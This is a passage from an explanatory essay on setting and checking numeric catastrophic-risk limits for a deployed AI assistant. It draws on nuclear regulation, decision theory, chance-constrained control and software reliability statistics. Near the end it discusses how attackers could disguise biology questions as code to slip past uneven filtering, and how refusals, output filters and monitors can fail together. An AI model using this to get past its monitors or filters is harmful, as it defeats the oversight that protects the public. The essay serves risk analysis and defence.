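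However, Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, partly because the technology has so many uses. A limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. And someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

They recommend a compromise in which a company defines a risk threshold, uses it to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use core damage as a stand-in for deaths. But EPRI could compare that stand-in with the underlying goal and find a margin, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI capabilities. The objection that risk estimates are unreliable also applies to capability thresholds, though less visibly, because somebody still has to judge how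 much risk a given capability creates.

Developers mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds behind them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Anthropic promises to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" it. Google DeepMind comes closer to a measure of risk, since one of its thresholds refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. None of these phrases specifies an acceptable probability. xAI and the coding company Magic emphasise numbers more than most, but METR describes those numbers as benchmarks, which measure performance on a test rather than how often people are harmed.

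The law doesn't set a figure for the limit either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk as part of deciding what is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers may add risk estimates but don't have to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

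Two papers from December 2025 describe how a developer could use a model's capabilities to estimate the probability of harm. Murray and colleagues take a specific scenario and multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these without AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given test score would change them. Each estimate is a range, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. This gives a result such as "a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit. They tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

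Suppose 50 groups a year each make two serious attempts to obtain and release a pathogen with the assistant's help. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, which equals the operator's whole limit. If each attempt would have had a 1 in 25,000 chance without the assistant, the assistant accounts for only 0.006 of that 0.01. An operator therefore has to state whether R covers all catastrophes in which the assistant played a part or only the increase it caused. Koessler and colleagues' example threshold, a maximum rise in the likelihood of a given amount of damage, counts only the increase.

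In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how regulators might use such results. Developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the output with limits society had set beforehand. The paper deliberately leaves the level of those limits to policymakers. Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators the most legitimate people to set them. But policymakers in the EU and California have left the choice to developers, so no one has committed to a figure.

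Nuclear regulation has moved partly in the same direction. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that under Part 53, a voluntary American licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives. They must still propose both and demonstrate how the reactor protects the public, whereas an AI developer can comply with SB 53 by describing dangerous capabilities.

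### Treating a small risk as zero

Any limit above zero accepts some risk. Under the more radical de minimis principle, a risk below a certain probability doesn't count at all, however bad the outcome. Philosophers take the name from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. An operator who accepted the principle could ignore any catastrophe that was improbable enough.

The French naturalist Buffon argued in his *Essai d'arithmétique morale* (1777) that people should treat any probability of about 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He calculated from mortality tables that a 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within the next day, and reasoned that the risk is negligible because a healthy man of that age doesn't fear it.

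Buffon wanted to solve a puzzle about a gamble called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 ducats if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one ducat to the average winnings, since the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The average is therefore infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Buffon's cut-off excludes games of 14 tosses or more, because a game that ends on the fourteenth toss has a probability of 1 in 16,384. The remaining games give a believable average of 13 ducats.

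Modern defenders use similar cases. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that somebody who always chooses the option with the best average outcome will pay for one tiny chance of a vast reward after another and end up needlessly poor. He would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, and suggests a cut-off of about one in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends a more flexible rule. He argues that decision-makers need not take account of infinitely small probabilities, just as a carpenter need not cut a plank to an infinitely exact length. For each decision there is some probability below which a rational person may ignore outcomes, but it can vary between decisions.

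The best-known objection concerns how to count, or "individuate", risks. Anyone can divide a large risk into parts small enough that each falls below the cut-off. Buffon's own example has this weakness, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each day adds up to 3.6% over a year. A man who ignores the daily risk may sensibly buy life insurance against the annual one.

The operator could abuse either cut-off. A 1% annual risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 37,000 per day, so an operator who applies Buffon's rule to each day can ignore it. Monton's far smaller cut-off does little harm when applied to each query, because 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries a year at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ each add up to less than 0.02%. But with a thousand tokens per answer, applying the same cut-off to each token would let the operator ignore a risk of 17% a year.

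Yoaav Isaacs (2016) turns this into an argument against Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*. He argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities must either accept enormous risks for trivial rewards or sometimes choose a plainly worse option. Smith replied that the argument depends on infinite decisions, which may not be legitimate, and that its conclusion is not as bad as Isaacs thinks. A flexible cut-off helps Smith somewhat, because he can lower it when someone faces a long series of risks. It helps a regulator much less, because an operator who can set a new cut-off for each decision can pick whichever one suits them.

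In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson (2020) present defenders of ignoring risks below a cut-off with a dilemma. If people apply the cut-off to each risk separately, they may ignore a practically certain death. For example, if a pollutant gives each of a billion people a one in ten million chance of dying, about 100 people will die. People could avoid this mistake by adding up all the relevant risks before applying the cut-off, but ordinary people and institutions seldom have the information to do that.

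One reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole prospect, the full range of ways things could turn out. Petra Kosonen examines this approach, tail discounting, in the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). The operator would list every way the coming year might go, from worst to best, and ignore a fixed slice of probability at each end. Each entry on the list is a complete year, so it no longer matters whether the operator counts by query, token or pathogen. Buffon's cut-off would reduce a 1% risk of catastrophe only slightly, to 0.99%.

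Tail discounting, however, removes the outcomes that matter most. If the 1% includes a 0.005% chance that a pathogen kills everyone, the rule ignores that chance, even if eliminating it would cost only a dollar. The counting problem also returns over time, because an operator who applies the rule to each day separately can still ignore the whole 1%. The rule works only if somebody applies it once, to the full life of the deployment.

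Discounting can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose the operator uses Buffon's cut-off and would pay for a safeguard against a catastrophe that has a probability of 1.5 in 10,000 if the product launches. A coin toss will decide whether it launches. Before the toss, the risk is 0.75 in 10,000, so the operator considers the safeguard worthless and cancels it. If the coin then favours a launch, the risk rises above the cut-off and the operator wants the safeguard back. In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), Kosonen shows that reversals like this leave people open to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

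Rejecting every cut-off also creates a serious problem, because tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate would then dominate every choice. Suppose somebody argues that launching the assistant has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of destroying a future that would have contained 10³⁰ lives. The expected loss is ten billion lives, more than the present population of the world. If the operator compares only expected losses, that argument outweighs everything the operator knows about ordinary users, and an equally speculative argument about the danger of not launching would reverse the decision.

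Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) why there is no comfortable middle position. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then offers ever longer lives at slightly worse odds. Each swap seems worth making, but after 10,000 of them, the chance of getting any extra life is about 1 in 22,000.

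Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it permits every exchange, because following it means giving up a sure good for a minute chance of a huge one. A theory that rules out an exchange at some point is timid, because following it means passing up an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Any cut-off like Buffon's or Monton's is timid. That may be the least bad choice, and critics of the cut-off must also accept one of these three options.

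Safety regulators avoid most of this trouble because they use a low probability to decide where to focus effort, without declaring the risk zero. ONR's lower level applies to a site's total risk over a year, so an operator can't get below it by dividing the risk by fault or by day. ONR also warns against changing how often an activity happens merely to reduce its annualised risk. The FAA will dismiss a single catastrophic fault when the physics behind it is so implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen, but a low calculated probability is not enough. The JAA wrote that even extensive experience without such a fault "can never be enough".

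### Fixed limits and weighing costs

A fixed limit stays the same regardless of how much safety costs or how useful the system is. The alternative is to weigh each reduction in risk against its cost. British law requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. American radiation rules have had a similar principle since the 1970s, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

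The United States is moving towards fixed limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed new radiation rules in response to a May 2025 executive order. According to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026), the proposal drops ALARA, keeps the existing dose limits and asks operators to comply with them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued that reactor designers had been "trying to hit a moving target", because two people may disagree about how much shielding is reasonable. The NRC concluded that ALARA as a separate requirement can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit".

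Predictability is an advantage of fixed limits, and an AI developer would want a definite figure for the same reason. But fixed limits are hard to defend on their own under the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is perfectly safe. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the NRC's proposal still calls this model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection. Under this model, some harm remains below any limit, and a company that has met the limit has no duty to prevent it, even if it could do so cheaply. Even when reducing exposure further has no measurable benefit, a risk too small to appear in health statistics can still kill somebody if enough people are exposed.

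An operator can meet a fixed risk limit and still leave out safeguards that are well worth their cost. Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill 500,000 people, and that a new safeguard would halve its probability from 1% a year to 0.5%. The safeguard would save 2,500 lives a year on average. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American agencies use, that is worth $25 billion a year. If the safeguard cost $100 million, refusing to install it would be indefensible, but an operator whose only duty was to keep the risk within 1% a year could still refuse.

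Weighing benefits against risks can also permit too much risk. If the assistant's medical advice saved 10,000 lives a year, a simple comparison of average deaths would allow a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. If the operator then found evidence that the advice saved 50,000, the permitted risk would rise to 10%. The operator profits from the launch and produces both estimates itself, so it has an incentive to overstate the benefits. The people who would die in a pandemic may also have gained nothing from the assistant and never agreed to the trade-off. A fixed limit protects them however much others benefit. Regulators can tighten it for especially exposed people, as American rules for oil and gas sites do near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues.

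ONR's framework combines the two approaches, which suits the assistant better than either alone. Risks above the upper level are unacceptable. Between the two levels, the operator must make every reasonably practicable improvement. That legal duty continues below the lower level, although inspectors focus elsewhere. Under this framework, the operator's 1% a year would be a ceiling, and the operator would have to adopt any safeguard that cheaply halved the risk. The ceiling would still need to be justified, because it is far above ONR's.

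## Dividing the limit across queries, steps and hazards

So far, the operator has given every query the same share of the 1% limit, although a request for a bread recipe is far less risky than a question about viruses. Control engineers, who design the software that steers robots, aircraft and industrial plants, have worked longest on how to divide such a limit. They write the limit as a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability.

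### From heating oil to moving vehicles

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method as a way to plan a series of decisions under uncertainty. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), it grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the production, storage and delivery of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. An early model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant preparing for a "clairvoyant malevolent competitor", although weather doesn't behave like one. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand could exceed what it had the resources to supply, as had already happened several times. The planners therefore replaced the opponent with a probability distribution and rewrote the policy as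 a rule that had to hold almost all the time.

Modern versions often involve a vehicle that must avoid obstacles. For example, a car might drive past four obstacles while its software checks its position 1,000 times. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of constraint, each with a counterpart for the assistant.

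| Constraint | What it limits for the car | What it would limit for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | the chance of hitting one obstacle at one step | the chance that one query causes one kind of catastrophe |
| Stage-wise | the chance of hitting any obstacle at one step | the chance that one query causes any catastrophe |
| Mission-wide | the chance of hitting anything during the drive | the chance of any catastrophe during the year |

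The same percentage means very different things in the three rows. A car with a 1% chance of a collision at each step is almost certain to crash within 1,000 steps if the steps are independent. Many authors use "joint chance constraint" for the stage-wise form, while others use it for the mission-wide form or for a stretch of time shorter than the mission. Wang and Gros therefore avoid the term.

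### Adding up the risks

A mission-wide constraint is usually the one that matters, but it is hard to calculate because it depends on how the car's positions at all 1,000 steps vary together. So engineers often replace it with a limit for each step, and make sure these limits add up to no more than the total.

This works because the probability that A or B happens equals the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability that both happen. Dropping the last term can never make the result too low. The same reasoning extends to any number of events, so the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. If each of n queries has the same failure rate p, the aggregate risk is at most np.

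Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, use it to work out how safe each step must be. Let S be the required probability that the whole mission is safe, N the number of steps and s the probability that any one step is safe. Each step fails with a probability of at most 1 − s, so the mission fails with a probability of at most N(1 − s). That must be no more than 1 − S, which gives:

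s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N

For a mission of 1,000 steps that must be safe with probability 0.99, s must be at least 0.999 + 0.00099 = 0.99999, so each step may fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts. For the assistant, the formula and the ceiling np both give 2.74 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query. If the operator also divides the limit equally among five kinds of catastrophe, each kind gets 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query.

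The calculation requires a known number of steps. If every step carries the same independent risk q, the chance of completing a mission of N steps safely is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows, however small q is. A car with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step has a 1% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, a 50% chance within about 69,000 and a 99% chance within about 460,000. An assistant with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63% chance of causing one within a century.

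To stay within 1% forever, the operator would have to keep reducing the annual share. It could allow 0.5% in the first year and halve the share every year after that. The total would never exceed 1%, but the tenth year would get less than 0.001%. Failure is not inevitable if the risk comes from a single hidden flaw that may not exist.

### How cautious the bound is

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) calculates how far the union bound can overstate the risk when failures tend to happen together. The overstatement is greatest when all N steps fail together or not at all, which makes the true risk 1/N of the limit. A planner who divided a 1% limit equally among 1,000 such steps would have a true risk of 0.001%, and might have accepted a much slower route to achieve it.

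Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ono and colleagues think the bound is close to exact in most problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another. Wang and Gros consider it very conservative for long missions. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) adds that the bound becomes more conservative as planners divide time into more steps. How conservative it is depends largely on how long a disturbance lasts compared with a step. If a gust pushes a drone into a forbidden area for one second, software that checks 100 times a second instead of once records 100 failures instead of one. The sum of the probabilities is then about 100 times as large, although the danger is the same.

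*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) measured the effect in simulation. A self-driving truck approached a crossing at the same time as a truck with a human driver, who might brake or keep going. The plan covered seven steps of 0.7 seconds each. A violation meant coming within about 60 cm of the other truck, and the limit on its probability was 5%. One version applied the limit to each step separately, while another used the union bound to apply it to the whole crossing.

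| Result over 10,000 simulated crossings | Limit on each step | Limit on the whole crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings with at least one violation | 4.94% | 1.72% |
| Average violations per crossing | 0.162 | 0.0499 |
| Crossings in which the self-driving truck safely went first | 49.96% | 47.57% |

When the limit applied to the whole crossing, the planner averaged almost exactly 0.05 violations per crossing, the most it was allowed. Violations came in runs of about three, so only 1.72% of crossings had any. When the limit applied to each of the seven steps, the proportion of crossings with a violation also stayed below 5%, but only because violations clustered. Seven separate 5% limits would have permitted up to 35%. The whole-crossing limit is stricter, but here the truck still went first almost as often under it. Under a third planner, which ruled out every possible collision, the truck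 never went first.

*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) names the bounds of Kwerel, Kounias and Hunter, which are sharper than Boole's, as candidates for future planners. Hunter's bound subtracts from the plain sum some of the probabilities that pairs of failures happen together. Suppose the assistant has three hazards, each with an annual probability of 0.4%. The plain sum is 1.2%, which is over the limit. If two of the hazards come from the same flaw and occur together with a probability of 0.3%, the sharper bound is 0.9%, which is within the limit. To claim this reduction, the operator would need evidence of how often the two hazards occur together, which is even harder to get than the rate of either one.

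### Giving some steps more risk than others

The shares of a risk limit don't have to be equal. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. A wide safety margin adds hardly any time on a straight, but at a corner it forces a longer path. A good driver therefore stays well away from the wall on the straights and passes close to it at the corners. The lap is faster than with a uniform margin, and the total risk can be the same. They call this risk allocation, and prove that any set of nonnegative shares works if their sum is within the limit.

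*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) summarises an earlier method by Ono and Williams that improves the shares over repeated rounds of planning. The planner starts with a route that satisfies every share. It then moves risk from the steps that leave much of their share unused to the steps where the limit constrains the route, and plans again. In tests described in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true risk far below the allocated risk, and this method closed most of the gap.

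Planners can sometimes divide the limit into fewer parts without any such search. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) considers obstacles with flat faces. With four obstacles of four faces each and 1,000 steps, an equal split across every face and step divides the limit into 16,000 parts. But a car that is safely beyond one face of an obstacle can't hit that obstacle, wherever the car is relative to the other three faces. The planner can give those three faces no risk, which leaves 4,000 parts, each four times as large.

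In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) go further and choose new shares every time the vehicle updates its plan. Fixed shares allow as much risk for a distant obstacle as for a nearby one, so most of the distant obstacle's share goes unused. At each update, their method also picks from a list prepared in advance how strongly the vehicle should correct for disturbances.

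Their method converts each share into a distance from the obstacle, assuming that disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with known statistics. When planners know only the mean and standard deviation, some use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires much larger distances. A car whose position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm illustrates the difference.

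| Risk allowed at one step | Margin if the error follows a bell curve | Margin if only its mean and standard deviation are known |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 31 cm | 3.2 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 43 cm | 32 m |
| 10⁻⁷ | 52 cm | 316 m |

If we assume a bell curve, making a step 10,000 times safer takes another 21 cm of margin. Without that assumption, it takes more than 300 metres, and the car could not use an ordinary road. Most of the apparent safety at low probabilities therefore comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

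The assistant's operator could also use unequal shares. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns dangerous biology, or about 36.5 million a year. The operator could allow 0.9% risk a year for these queries and 0.1% for all the others. The limit would then be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each biology query and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for any other. Compared with equal shares, the biology limit is 9,000 times looser, while the other is only ten times stricter. This puts most of the allowance where failures are hardest to prevent. But a dangerous question that a filter mistakes for a harmless one counts against the stricter limit, so this approach depends on how well the filter sorts queries.

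Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a similar budget for AI systems in general. They define risk as expected harm and divide the largest acceptable amount among datasets, hardware and models. Their monitoring system would estimate how much of the budget each component is using and adjust the components to stay within it. They don't claim the three are causally independent, and they assign any harm from interactions to one component or another as part of the calibration.

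The union bound doesn't need independence either, but it needs a list of every way the system can fail. Banerjee and Raju call their three components a "deliberately restricted first approximation", to which developers can add others, such as human oversight and the setting where people use the system. Those additions are essential for the assistant, because a person who asks it for help making a pathogen is not part of the dataset, the hardware or the model.

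### Simulating whole missions

Constraining the whole mission directly also avoids the bound's excess caution. Dynamic programming, a standard method for planning a series of decisions, works backwards from the last step and needs quantities that it can add up one step at a time. The probability of a safe mission isn't a sum of the risks at each step, because the steps are correlated. Wang and Gros show that an exact solution exists if the planner carries an extra variable from step to step, but this variable is a function rather than a number, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

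The scenario approach is more practical. A planner draws many random sequences of disturbances, each lasting the whole mission, and looks for the best plan that stays safe in all of them. It doesn't have to know the probability distribution, only to be able to draw independent samples from it. Wang and Gros use this formula for the number of samples:

number of scenarios ≥ 2/(1 − S) × (ln(1/β) + d)

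Here β (beta) is the accepted chance that an unlucky draw of scenarios produces a plan that misses the target S, and d is the number of quantities the planner can adjust. With S at 0.99, β at one in a million and d at ten, the planner needs 4,764 scenarios. Reducing β to one in a trillion raises this only to 7,527, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing the permitted risk from 1% to 0.1%, by raising S to 0.999, multiplies the number of scenarios by ten.

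If the operator used this formula to tune ten settings of the assistant's safeguards, each scenario would be a full year of traffic, and the operator would have to simulate 4,764 years, or about 1.7 quadrillion queries. The formula also assumes a convex problem, in which a blend of two acceptable plans is always acceptable. Training a large language model isn't a convex problem, and the model may have a trillion adjustable parameters instead of ten.

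Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, needed far fewer sampled scenarios than earlier methods because they limited the average proportion of time steps with a violation, rather than the chance of any violation during the mission. In a test with a limit of 10%, their controller used 19 scenarios per step and broke the constraint 9.87% of the time. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios and broke it about 0.05% of the time, which was far more cautious than the limit required.

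A limit on the average violation rate over time suits low-stakes settings, such as a room that may occasionally get too cold or a wind turbine blade that can take a certain amount of stress over its life, but not catastrophes. In the 10,000-step test, the controller committed 987 violations, a rate of 9.87%, and was still within its limit.

### Changing the plan midway

Most controllers update their plans as they go, which raises the question of how much risk the updated plan can take. Wang and Gros define the remaining mission-wide probability of safety as the chance that the rest of the mission is safe, given the system's current state. If the original plan had a probability S of success, this remaining probability can differ from S in individual missions, but its average across missions is still S at every later point, counting missions that have already failed as zero.

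Suppose a drive has a 99% chance of ending safely and no danger in its first half. Nine times in ten, the driver finds a dry road at the midpoint and has a 99.9% chance of finishing safely. One time in ten, the road is icy and the chance is only 90.9%. The average is still 99%, so the plan met its limit, but a driver on the ice faces a 9.1% risk.

Applying the original 99% again at the midpoint would be a mistake. On the dry road, this would let the driver increase the risk from 0.1% to 1%. On ice, there may be no way to reach 99%, so the risk would stay at 9.1%. The overall risk would rise from 1% to 1.81%.

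Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one. From the current position, the new plan must have at least γ (gamma) times the old plan's chance of success, where γ is 1 or slightly less. Such a plan always exists, because the controller can keep the old one. The guarantee for the whole mission is the initial probability multiplied by the γ for each update. In their test, the first plan had a guaranteed success rate of 98%, and ten updates at γ = 0.99 reduced the guarantee to 88.63%. In 100,000 simulated missions, the controller succeeded 99.88% of the time. The failure rate was about a hundredth of what the guarantee allowed, because the scenario approach had produced very cautious plans.

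The assistant's operator faces the same choice halfway through the year. If the failure rate is known and constant, about 0.5% of risk remains for the next six months after six months without a catastrophe. An operator who restarted with a full 1% because of the clean record would be planning for a total of about 1.5%.

Now suppose attackers discover a new technique in June, and the risk for the rest of the year rises to 5%. Under Wang and Gros's rule, the operator could continue with a plan no worse than the old one, because January's 1% already included a small chance of a bad June. That works for a company that runs thousands of drives, since the proportion that end safely will settle at S or higher. But the operator runs this year only once, and the public would face a 5% risk from June onwards, whatever the average was in January. Forcing the operator to restrict or withdraw the assistant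 would require a second limit, on the remaining risk at any moment.

### Splitting the doubt

Ono and colleagues' proof for unequal shares applies to any statements that are true or false, so it covers the parts of an argument as well as the steps of a drive. If a conclusion follows from two premises, and the analyst's doubts about them are δ₁ and δ₂, the doubt about the conclusion is at most δ₁ + δ₂. An analyst who wants at most 1% total doubt can divide it between the premises in any proportion. The best division depends on how much more evidence each premise needs as its share gets smaller.

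Suppose the analyst's first premise is that the assistant's failure rate in tests is below a certain figure. The evidence needed for such a premise often grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ₁, where δ₁ is the doubt allowed about the premise. In the scenario formula with one adjustable quantity, cutting δ₁ tenfold, from 0.5% to 0.05%, takes 37% more samples.

The second premise is that real use is not much worse than the tests. The analyst measures the gap between real use and the tests in K earlier deployments, and assumes that the gap this time will be no larger than the largest of those. If the assistant is like a random draw from the same group, the chance that its gap is larger is at most 1/(K + 1). Keeping the doubt to 0.5% therefore requires 199 earlier deployments, and keeping it to 0.05% requires 1,999.

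An equal split is inefficient here. If the analyst gives 0.05% to the first premise and 0.95% to the second, the argument needs 37% more tests but only 105 earlier deployments instead of 199, which is still far more than any frontier developer can cite. The operator also has less than 1% to distribute, because its annual limit has to cover both doubt about the premises and the failures it expects if they are true. If it sets aside half the limit for doubt, the limit on the failure rate falls to 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query.

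### Weather, walls and attackers

Neither the union bound nor the rule for changing plans requires a bell curve or independent failures, so both apply to an AI deployment as well as to a car. The probabilities that go into them are harder to obtain for an AI deployment. Engineers can measure how wind pushes a drone, but nobody has a comparable distribution for what hundreds of millions of people will ask an assistant. Börve and colleagues faced this problem with a single human driver, and they acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold when the planner relies on a machine-learned model of what the driver will do. All their controllers avoided collisions in 100 simulated lane changes with such a model, but 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of nearly 3%.

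A drive also has a destination, so the number of steps to divide the risk among is roughly known in advance, but the assistant's operator has to forecast how much traffic it will get and how long it will stay in service.

The largest difference is that the assistant has opponents. Charnes and colleagues could drop the malevolent competitor from their model because demand for heating oil depended on the weather. A racing driver can leave a narrow margin beside a wall because the wall is fixed. But an attacker who notices that the assistant checks programming questions less carefully than biology questions can disguise a biology question as code. The operator's division of the risk then raises the failure rate for programming questions.

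The union bound still holds in that case, but only if it uses the rates that apply after attackers have adapted. The operator would therefore have to base the limit for attacks on the success rate at the weakest point attackers can find, not on the average over all queries.

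## Estimating failure rates too rare to observe

To compare the assistant with any of these limits, the operator has to estimate how often it fails. If it fails once in 36 trillion queries, testers will almost certainly see no failures. Testing without a failure still provides some evidence about the failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers draw n independent queries from the traffic that the assistant will face, and it passes every one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be about e^(−np). High rates make a clean record unlikely, so the testers can choose a small doubt δ and rule out every rate that would have produced one with a probability below δ. The highest rate left is the one for which e^(−nε) equals δ, which gives:

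ε = ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n tests without a failure support the claim that p is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A single failure in the n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

| Clean tests | Highest rate left at 95% confidence | Expected catastrophes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
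| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 110 million |
| 10⁹ (a day of traffic) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,100 |
| 3.65 × 10¹¹ (a year of traffic) | 8.2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 |
| 1.1 × 10¹⁴ (300 years of traffic) | 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |

A full year of tests without a failure could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the assistant causes three catastrophes a year. To support the operator's limit, the testers would need about 300 years' worth of traffic. Using more computers would save time but would not lower the total cost, because each test costs about as much as answering a real query. Even then, the remaining 5% doubt would be larger than the operator's 1% allowance.

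Concentrating tests on dangerous queries helps a great deal. With the earlier unequal shares, each biology query has a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which 12 billion biology tests without a failure would support. Those tests would take as much computing as 12 days of ordinary traffic. But the other queries have a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and testing that would take 3,000 years of traffic. The operator would need some other reason to believe those queries are harmless.

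Nuclear engineers use the same calculation with a much looser target. When they simulate a reactor losing its coolant, they are unsure of many inputs, such as how fast water escapes, so they draw these at random for each run and record the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. Under the 95/95 rule, they must be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within the temperature limit. If more than 5% of outcomes broke the limit, the chance that n runs would all stay within it would be less than 0.95ⁿ. That figure is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 clean runs are enough. This number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or how the temperatures are distributed.

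The 95/95 rule makes sense for a reactor because the 5% applies only after a serious accident has begun, and such accidents are rare. It would be unsuitable for the assistant's ordinary traffic, because after 59 answers without a failure, the testers could be 95% confident only that no more than 5% of answers fail, which allows 50 million failures a day.

### Even odds after a clean year

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a clean record tells somebody who has no other information. Suppose every failure rate λ (lambda) seems equally plausible at first. After a clean period of length t, each rate has a weight of t·e^(−λt). A system with that rate survives a further period s with probability e^(−λs). Multiplying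 the two and adding over all rates gives:

chance of a further clean period s = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half. One clean year therefore gives only even odds that the next will be clean, and the operator would need 99 clean years to raise that chance to 99%. The table gives 300 years because it uses the highest failure rate that remains plausible, while the formula averages over all the plausible rates.

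An analyst who already has good reason to expect a low rate can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier reason. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, but found none that could support a claim of a failure rate as low as aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even 10,000 computers tested side by side would run for 11 years on average before the first failure. Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program would not avoid the need for such tests, as engineers had hoped. If each of three versions fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000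 per hour, and they fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of one in a billion. But they pointed out that nobody can confirm independence at that level without running the same infeasible test, and experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

Multiplying the failure rates of an AI system's layers of protection can understate the risk that they all fail together. Suppose an assistant's own refusals, a filter on its answers and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in 10,000. Testers can confirm each rate with 30,000 tests in which the layer misses nothing. The combined rate is 10⁻¹² only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker looks for a request that all three miss.

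### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

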